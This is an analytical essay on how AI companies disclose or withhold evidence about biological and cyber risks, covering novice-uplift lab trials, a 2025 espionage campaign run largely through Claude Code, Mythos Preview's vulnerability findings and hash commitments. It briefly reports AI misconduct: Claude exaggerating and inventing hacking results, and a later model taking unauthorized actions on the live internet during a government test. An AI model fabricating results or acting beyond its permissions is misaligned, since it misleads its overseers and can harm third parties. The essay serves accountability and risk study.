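The June 2026 letter on DNA orders, which all five leaders signed, was much more specific about defence. Under its proposal, as described in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once*, companies that make DNA to order would have to scan each order for "sequences of concern", check that the customer is legitimate, and keep records that investigators might later use. The signatories argued that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it. The proposal is detailed enough for a legislator to start drafting a bill, but it would teach a terrorist nothing about making a weapon.

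AI leaders could easily be specific about this subject because most of the new duties would fall on another industry, although Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that some DNA makers signed too. In the same week, OpenAI also proposed stricter federal vetting of AI models than the plan in a recent executive order.

In July, Axios reported that leaders were blunter about pathogens in private than in public. The column didn't name the leaders or give their estimates of the odds, so it is hard to tell how far their private and public views differ. The gap may be small for Amodei, who had already written that biology was "by far the area I'm most worried about". If other leaders are more frightened than they admit, they are withholding their assessment of the risk, and fear of guiding attackers would not justify that.

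Axios itself published estimates of the risk. It called a pandemic made with AI plausible but not likely, and cited a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Even with efforts to reduce the risk, the researchers gave a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They gave a separate 12 percent to AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Without those efforts, both figures rose above 20 percent. These estimates are opinions and may be wrong, but readers know what the researchers think.

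The objection Amodei took most seriously was that attackers may not be interested, and information about real users would help assess it. Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens, according to a September 2026 article in Japanese, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. This suggests some interest, though asking a chatbot is far from attempting an attack. The article also reports that quite a few scientists consider current protections sufficient.

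### Can outsiders test a claim without the data?

In 2023 sceptics complained that the warnings rested on too little evidence. Semafor's reporter thought nobody had yet shown that chatbots raised the risk of bioterrorism more than search engines did. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, argued that a model could not replace "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory. She also said each stage of making a weapon needs different specialists.

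Anthropic's critics couldn't repeat its experiment because they didn't know what the experts had asked or how they had scored the answers. If the critics ran a different test and found no danger, Anthropic could reply, perhaps correctly, that its own secret test was better. But a claim should be less persuasive when outsiders can't check it, even if the speaker is honest.

A company can answer much of this objection without publishing anything dangerous. Readers mainly need to know how a study worked, who took part, what the researchers compared them with, and how large the difference was. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports all of this for its laboratory trial. Anthropic's 2023 post contrasts with that paper.

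| | Anthropic, 2023 | Hong and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Experts questioned a model for more than 150 hours | Random assignment to two groups, then eight weeks of laboratory work |
| Participants | "Top biosecurity experts", number unstated | 153 novices |
| Comparison group | None | 76 of the novices, who had the internet but no AI |
| Result | Effects "likely small today" | 5.2% of the AI group finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group |

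The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which was exploring a new problem and did not claim to have run a trial. Still, nothing in the right-hand column would help someone make a weapon. Hong and colleagues also asked a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to review the risks of publishing the work, and the board approved publication.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a checklist for reporting tests in which a model answers questions about chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and elsewhere to develop its 28 criteria. A company should state, for instance, how many questions it asked, whether the model's safeguards were on, how human experts did, and what result would have changed its conclusion. If any of this information is too sensitive to publish,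 the paper advises the company to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and to publish a statement from that body.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published in spring 2025, before the checklist existed. These reports were among the most detailed then available, but all three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully described how its testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or said concretely what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong.

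Some omissions had nothing to do with attackers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one human score came from a harder version of the test, which favors the model. The human scores were already in published research, so leaving them out didn't keep any information from attackers.

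OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a multiple-choice test of virology troubleshooting. When the test's makers later ran both models on the harder format they recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI was probably not being evasive, because it disclosed the format it used and the recommendation came out after its report. But anyone who read only the 59 percent scores would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

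Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on "bioweapons knowledge" but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured the ability to recite facts or the very different ability to plan an attack. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed would have helped, as it did when OpenAI published one in 2024. Reed and colleagues suggest that details about how testers drew out a model's abilities might be missing because they could help attackers or because they are commercially valuable. An independent reviewer could look at them in either case. Reed and colleagues studied only three reports, and their impression is that companies' reporting has become more detailed over time.

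### What happened when novices entered the laboratory

Models are now very good at biology questions, and they make novices much better at answering them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts with the internet provided a comparison on four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have.

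A laboratory study is a harder test because participants have to carry out the advice. In summer 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Active Site, gave 153 novices a laboratory, safety training and a set of goals, but no instructions. Three core tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that companies add to block dangerous requests.

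Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group finished all three core tasks. With so few successes, this difference means almost nothing. The AI group did better on four of the trial's five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

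This result was reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also didn't test obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, or combining the separate tasks into one continuous project, all of which would matter to a real attacker.

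One of the trial's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the trial had surprised most experts and led several to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company that has days or weeks between training a model and releasing it can't run a trial like this each time, so the author suggested running one about every six months. Lack of time is a fair reason for having no laboratory results at launch, but it doesn't explain why a company would withhold results it already has.

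Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge had seemed to hold up. Then, in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a task that begins with choices a person can make at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent.

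Bad advice, as well as poor manual skills, had therefore held many of them back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio scientists had already argued in October that inexperience was weak protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The 41 percent figure slightly supports their argument, though the people who got that far may have been unusually able.

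### How the 2023 forecast turned out

Amodei's forecast of two to three years would come due between July 2025 and July 2026, and the laboratory trial took place at the very start of that period. At that point his forecast was about half right. Models could answer many expert-level questions, as he had expected, but they had not filled in "all the missing pieces". They still gave novices wrong advice on important steps, and having a model did not clearly help people finish the work.

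By the end of the period, the forecast looked better because newer models had stopped making some of those mistakes. But Rodriguez and colleagues only checked the newer models' advice and did not run another laboratory trial with novices. Better advice makes success more likely, but measuring how much more likely would require a new trial.

The absence of a known AI-assisted biological attack doesn't show whether Amodei's forecast was right. He was predicting what models could do without safeguards, and Anthropic and some other companies had added safeguards by then. Also, few people may have wanted to attempt such an attack, as the sceptics had suggested.

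The forecast is also hard to score because "substantial risk" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent. Before the trial's results came out, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, so readers can see how far off the predictions were. In 2023 Amodei could have said, for example, that he saw a 40 percent chance that by July 2026 an unprotected model would double a novice's chance of success in the laboratory. People could have checked that forecast, and it would have told an attacker nothing useful.

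## What have companies disclosed and withheld about cyberattacks?

Outsiders can check claims about cyberattacks more easily than claims about biological weapons. Real attacks leave traces on victims' computers, and a software flaw is fairly safe to describe once people have installed the fix. Security experts have examined two of Anthropic's claims closely. In November 2025 the company reported that spies had used its model to carry out most of a hacking campaign, and in April 2026 it announced that a new model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Both times it withheld most of the technical evidence. Fear of guiding attackers is a good reason to withhold details of the flaws, but not the traces of the spying.

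### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

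Anthropic admitted that spies had used Claude to attack real victims, and it explained in general terms how they had got the model to cooperate. It also wrote that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

The 80 to 90 percent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the speed and number of the group's requests, but did not explain how it turned these into a percentage. The figure also covers only tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Anthropic's report didn't include this estimate, which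 is easier to understand than the percentage.

CyberScoop's article opened by saying that Anthropic had claimed at least 30 breaches, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

Security experts complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, noted the omission, said defenders could already detect the techniques described, and saw nothing in the report that they could act on.

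Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she asked which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary hacking tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the model's work was. She wrote that defenders would find it harder to learn from the attack without specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures.

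Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop.

### Would publishing the indicators have helped attackers?

An indicator of compromise is usually something like the internet address of a server that the hackers used. Other criminals can't do much with that address, so u is close to zero in the rule for when to publish.

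The hackers themselves could learn from a published list which servers to abandon. This can be a good reason to delay publication while investigators are still watching a group. But Anthropic had banned the group's accounts in September, so by November the hackers knew somebody had noticed them.

The benefit to defenders (d) is harder to estimate. Hackers change servers often, and this group relied mostly on widely available tools, which leave few distinctive traces, but old indicators can still help in searching old records. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it could not know whether the same people had attacked other organizations without it. A chemical manufacturer with no information-sharing agreement would have had no list of indicators to check its records against.

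Private sharing therefore answers only part of Beaumont's objection. It reached some of the defenders who could use the indicators but probably missed many others, and publishing the indicators would have carried little danger. Other companies publish such details. According to The Stack, the security firm Volexity had released indicators a month earlier for a group of suspected Chinese hackers who also appeared to be using AI. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a security firm that investigates victims' networks probably sees more of these indicators than an AI company does.

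Klein did not say that publishing the indicators would help attackers, and he gave CyberScoop no other reason for keeping them private. Anthropic may have been protecting victims' confidentiality or a continuing investigation. It may also have wanted publicity without much scrutiny. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He had an interest too, because Meta had released such models.

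Fear of guiding attackers is a better reason for withholding some of the details Easterly requested than others. Other hackers could use the exact prompts and the code as templates. But she also asked how often people had to intervene and how often the model was wrong. Anthropic could have answered with two numbers that wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

The company could also reasonably withhold some of its evidence that the hackers were Chinese, since spies who learn how investigators identified them can change their habits. Klein said he could not reveal everything, but he mentioned that the group worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

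### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing so that they could start fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

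Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical case for the announcement in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so they left out the details and usually didn't name the software. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

Fear of guiding attackers is about as good a reason for withholding details here as it can be, since Anthropic could tell the maintainers privately. Carlini and colleagues still published some evidence. In one experiment, they gave Mythos Preview flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, and it produced a working attack 181 times. Anthropic's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. They disclosed that the test left out some of the browser's protections.

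They also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. This suggests that the model greatly helps people without security training, but it is an anecdote, and the report doesn't say how many engineers tried or failed. The detailed demonstrations used flaws that already had patches, including two patched more than a year earlier. An attacker would gain little from these, and other experts could still judge the quality of the work.

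Anthropic handled this announcement better than the espionage report, because it explained what it was leaving out, why, and when it expected to publish. But readers still had to take its most dramatic claim, that there were thousands of serious flaws, on trust, and the company had a commercial interest in being believed. Fortune (2026) reported that in June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, just over a week after filing confidentially to sell shares on the stock market. The release was consistent with the April announcement, which had described a plan to develop safeguards and then offer similar models widely.

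### How a hash commitment works

To let people check some of its claims later, Anthropic published 15 hash commitments in April. A commitment is a bit like a sealed envelope that everyone can see but nobody can open. It works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document about a flaw, or a program that demonstrates it, and keeps the file secret.
2. It runs the file through a public mathematical function called SHA-3, which turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The version it used in April gives 56 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different one.
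3. It publishes the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.
4. After the maintainer has had time to fix the flaw, Anthropic publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3 and compare the result with the original string. If the two match, Anthropic had exactly this file when it published the string.

The last step works because nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Anthropic therefore can't learn of a flaw from other people and then pretend to have found it first.

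Secrecy also depends on the file being hard to guess. Suppose a friend claims to know the score of Saturday's match and sends you the hash of "Rovers win 2-1". You could hash every likely score until one matched. A report on a software flaw is usually too long and detailed to guess this way.

Until Anthropic opens a commitment, nobody can tell from the string what is in the file, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty. Opening it shows that the document existed when Anthropic made the commitment and hasn't changed since. An expert would still have to reproduce the flaw and work out what an attacker could do with it to establish that it is severe.

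Commitments can also mislead people about how typical a result is. Someone could commit to ten scores for a game and open only the one that came true. Anthropic partly ruled this out by listing all 15 strings in advance and promising to open every one. But it had chosen those 15 from thousands of findings, and it described some of them as especially important and interesting. Even if all 15 turned out to be severe, readers could conclude little about the rest.

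### Did Anthropic open the April commitments on time?

Anthropic promised to open each commitment within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, which allowed 90 days for a fix and 45 more for users to install it. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August 2026. Anthropic did not publish the reporting dates, and in April it had not yet reported all the flaws, so outsiders can't calculate the exact deadline for each commitment. But by early December, the deadline had passed for any flaw reported before late July.

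On 17 July the announcement still showed all 15 strings with no documents attached. The documents were not necessarily overdue, and it is unclear whether Anthropic released them later. It has published reports on flaws that may be among the 15, including *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, about a critical flaw in a widely used encryption library. But a new report on the same flaw is not enough to verify the April commitment. Someone has to run the original April file through the version of SHA-3 used originally and get the same 56 characters.

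The public ledger Anthropic started in May has a separate commitment for each finding and uses a different version of SHA-3, so its hashes can't be compared directly with those from April. Publishing the 15 original files next to their hashes would settle the question and would carry little risk for flaws that now have patches.

Disclosure through the ledger started slowly. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and that the company had not revealed any of them. He added that Anthropic's policy allowed extensions and a 45-day wait after a patch, so a finding could be past 90 days without breaking the policy. Anthropic has since shortened its deadlines, but the new ones apply only to flaws reported from 1 January 2027,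 according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The earlier deadlines still cover everything it had reported by November.

The ledger is a good example of publishing evidence without revealing the method. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, the public sees only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after it reports the flaw and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic (2026) explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. A hash proves that a document existed by the time the public could see the hash, but readers have to trust Anthropic about any earlier date.

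### What the ledger contained by November

According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 when it first published figures on 22 May. The numbers were much larger by 2 November.

| Stage | Findings on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
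| Candidates that those firms judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws with patches | 629 |

In April, VulnCheck could find only one publicly listed flaw that anyone had explicitly credited to Project Glasswing. By November, it had counted 442 credited to Anthropic. Because VulnCheck is one of the project's harshest critics, its count leaves little doubt that Anthropic's models found a large number of real flaws.

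The firms reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates and concentrated on those that looked most serious, so the 94.2 percent figure can't be applied to the whole set to conclude that Anthropic has found nearly 36,000 real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The firms are outsiders, but they are not entirely independent, because Anthropic engaged them.

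The percentage also does not apply to every report that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without the outside check and warns that these may contain false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

The ledger is also an imperfect test of the April announcement. It combines Mythos Preview's results with those of other Claude models, and it covers only open-source software, so it can't confirm that Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system. Windows, for example, is not open source. In May Anthropic reported that a release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, had contained more than five times as many patches as usual. This is consistent with the claim, but it doesn't show how many of the patched flaws the model found or how serious they were.

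### Why critics counted only 217 fixes

On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 217 fixed flaws. Two days later, Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, written for the trade publication Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic had not responded to his request for comment by then.

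Both 217 and 629 are correct, but they count different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 flaws, while Anthropic had marked 217 as "fixed" in individual ledger entries. Delay probably explains much of the gap, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches and waits after a patch before revealing details.

The increase in fixes depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since September but only 15 fixes, which VulnCheck called damning. That figure counts only entries marked "fixed", which rose from 202 to 217. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded Anthropic's broader total of patched flaws in September as 421. By that measure, maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by November.

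VulnCheck also compared the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives a success rate of about 0.6 percent. Most of those candidates had never been reported to a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them. It is fairer to compare the 629 patches with the 5,087 reports, which gives 12 percent. That is about double the 6 percent in May, but thousands of reported flaws still have no known patch.

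VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to dismiss. In October Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, saying that its own capacity to check findings was the bottleneck. The ledger included 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic lowered its November totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, and it disclosed the change. The correction made its figures more reliable, but maintainers had already had to deal with the duplicate reports.

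### How serious are the flaws?

In April Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of "high- and critical-severity" flaws, so the ratings matter as much as the count. Claude rates each flaw first. For flaws in the ledger that outside firms have also rated, the firms' ratings match Claude's 88 percent of the time. Claude rated 302 of these flaws critical, but the firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56 percent, and lowered most of the rest to high.

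The firms rated 1,411 of the 1,868 flaws in this comparison high or critical. These published ratings don't yet prove Anthropic's April claim, but it could still be right, because the comparison leaves out many flaws that the firms judged valid.

Maintainers were less impressed than the firms. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers know how people use their software, and a flaw that seems severe may be in code that an attacker can rarely reach. They also use their own rules to rate severity, so a lower rating does not always mean that Claude misunderstood the flaw.

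Anthropic sent 45 reports to the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. By early November they had assessed 25, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejecting the other 19 as not vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, so its results may not be typical. But they show why maintainers might not welcome thousands of unchecked reports.

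### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic said?

An outside test supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in December 2026 that Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to beat the institute's small simulated network. An evaluator outside Anthropic had therefore seen the model carry out an attack, which readers of the April announcement could not see for themselves. The network was weakly defended, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

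The institute later tested a successor, Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the institute had reported on 4 August. These actions are evidence of what a later model can do outside a simulation, but they are of little use in assessing the flaws claimed in April.

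Another doubt was whether Mythos Preview could do anything that publicly available models couldn't. A week after the announcement, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could reproduce key parts of the published examples, which would weaken the case for secrecy. But Vidoc, itself a security company, tested cases that were already public, and a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists. Vidoc also conceded that getting reliable results was still the hard part. A Firefox experiment suggests a large gap between the models on that part, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself.

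VulnCheck raised a different objection to the talk of danger. Of the 442 flaws, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers learned about them, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. As with GPT-2, a lack of known misuse cannot show whether the caution was unnecessary or successful.

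## When do leaders say they soften their language, and what do they fear?

AI company leaders say they moderate their tone because alarming talk could make people give up, become violent or turn against the industry. They seldom mention mass panic, although critics and headline writers often assume that is their fear. The fears they name are mostly good reasons to speak calmly, but much weaker reasons to leave out a test result or an estimate of the odds.

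### Four effects of a frightening warning

Suppose, as before, that a company finds its model can help untrained people shut down a city's water supply. If it warns the public, four things could go wrong:

- Mass panic: residents fight over bottled water while the taps still work.
- Fatalism: the council decides that an attack is bound to succeed and cancels its order for backup pumps.
- Violence: someone sets fire to the chief executive's house.
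- Political backlash: voters elect a council that bans AI from every public building, including the system that finds leaks.

People who give warnings can also face backlash. If a year passes without an attack, residents may decide that the company raised a false alarm and ignore whatever it says next.

The first three effects are bad for almost everyone. A backlash against AI is bad for AI companies, but it may be good for the public if the voters are right. A leader who softens a warning to prevent a backlash could therefore be protecting the city, the company or both.

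The company could word its warning in several ways (all invented):

- "This is a nightmare. Eight in ten novices shut down our replica plant, and a real attack will probably come within two years."
- "Eight in ten novices shut down our replica plant. A real attack will probably come within two years, but backup pumps would limit the damage."
- "Our tests raised important questions about water security, and we are working on them with our partners."

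The second version is calmer than the first but keeps the test result and the estimate, while the third leaves both out. Any of the four fears could justify choosing the second version over the first. To justify the third, the company would have to argue that the facts would do harm even if it presented them calmly and said what the city could do.

### Amodei on doomerism

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about fatalism and backlash. He asks people to avoid "doomerism", which for him includes thinking about AI's dangers "in a quasi-religious way" and believing that doom is inevitable. He calls the latter "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

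He doesn't explain in this parenthesis how the belief would fulfil itself, but a legislator who thinks an engineered pandemic is certain may not bother to require DNA screening, and a student who thinks so may not go into vaccine research. Both choices would make the pandemic more likely. The belief fulfils itself only if people respond to it by giving up rather than trying harder, which experiments on frightening messages can help test.

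Amodei used the word more broadly on a panel at Davos that January. In the World Economic Forum transcript, he describes doomerism as the view that "there's nothing we can do or this is the most likely outcome". These are very different views, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent may still be working to lower it. Calling that person a doomer discourages people from stating high estimates, even calmly.

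Amodei's own essay comes close to fatalism. He calls stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies or countries would build it anyway. A critic could call this belief self-fulfilling too, since companies that all hold it will keep building. Amodei does propose gaining some time by denying advanced chips to autocracies, so that democracies can build more carefully.

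The backlash his essay describes is mainly against people who warn about AI. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible of them became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They borrowed the language of religion and science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks it was already clear that this would provoke a backlash and leave the issue polarized and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

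Amodei presents part of this account as his impression, and it is hard to check. Politicians might have lost interest in the dangers anyway. Near the end of the essay, he gives another explanation: AI can earn trillions of dollars a year, so even the simplest restraints meet strong resistance. If money was the main cause, calmer language in 2023 would have changed little.

In the same essay, he still calls on the people who know AI best to "simply tell the truth" about humanity's situation, and says he is now doing so more explicitly himself. This is consistent with his warning about doomerism if that warning is about tone rather than content.

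By that standard, the essay falls short on the odds. He gives no probability for a biological attack, and he writes that nothing in his list of concerns is meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood". He also says that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, which could mean 60 percent or 95 percent. He may not have a number he trusts, which would be an honest reason to leave it out. Fear of fatalism would be a poor reason, because hearing that the odds are good gives people a reason to keep trying.

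### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say had gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Officials said the document also contained threats against Altman.

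Altman responded that day with a blog post that included a photograph of his husband and their small child. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He also called for a "society-wide response" to the threats from AI, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

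Altman asked for a change of tone while repeating that the danger was real. He was worried about violence, and the passages these outlets quote do not contain the word "panic". A headline writer added it in Riverfront Times' *Sam Altman Wants to ‘De-Escalate’ AI Panic*.

Altman also wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He was referring to a critical profile of him in The New Yorker, not to warnings about pandemics or cyberattacks. He had called the profile "incendiary", but The Decoder reports that he later described this as a "bad word choice". As Lozano and Oyekanmi describe them, the court documents mention the suspect's views on extinction and AI executives, but not the profile.

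San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, linked the attack to the wider debate, saying the country should reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI's future impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported her remarks, pointed out that industry leaders, including Altman, had themselves said AI could lead to mass destruction.

The suspect's document makes it plausible that talk of extinction played some part, but one attack can't show how large that part was, and many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. About two years before the attack, the suspect had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that has issued grave warnings about AI, and he had since posted about 34 messages there. The group said that none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also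 warns about AI, both condemned the attack.

Even if the warnings did contribute, keeping test results more secret would probably not have helped, because the claim that AI could end humanity was already public and could frighten people without laboratory data. Fear of violence is a reason to avoid presenting extinction as certain or particular people as enemies, but a poor reason to hide how often novices succeed in a test.

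Some anger about AI has little to do with fear of catastrophe. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "no data centers". Softer language about biological weapons would probably not have prevented that shooting.

### The fear of unpopular AI

A week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports these remarks alongside the recent violence, polls showing that AI is unpopular, and Amodei's and Suleyman's forecasts of job losses.

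In the quoted remarks, Lehane didn't specify which consequences he meant or mention panic. He complained about two extremes, people who promise everyone a life of leisure in beachside homes and "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He also said extreme predictions had not come true. The best response to a wrong prediction is to correct it. Evidence that AI has not yet destroyed many jobs doesn't show how dangerous it is in a terrorist's hands.

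Lehane's remedy was for AI companies to do "a much better job" of explaining why AI will be good for people. He had raised that theme in January, when he published an "AI populist" agenda describing AI as "a basic right", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Talking about AI's benefits doesn't necessarily hide its dangers, but it doesn't inform people about them.

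In May, he was clearer that he feared a political backlash. Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) reported that he was worried about the rising risk of unpopular AI and thought bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create.

At least one senior OpenAI executive also saw a positive tone as a way to beat a rival. In an April memo to staff about competition, chief revenue officer Denise Dresser wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", on restriction and on the belief that a small elite should control AI. She predicted that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic. The memo does not prove that Altman's or Lehane's concerns were insincere.

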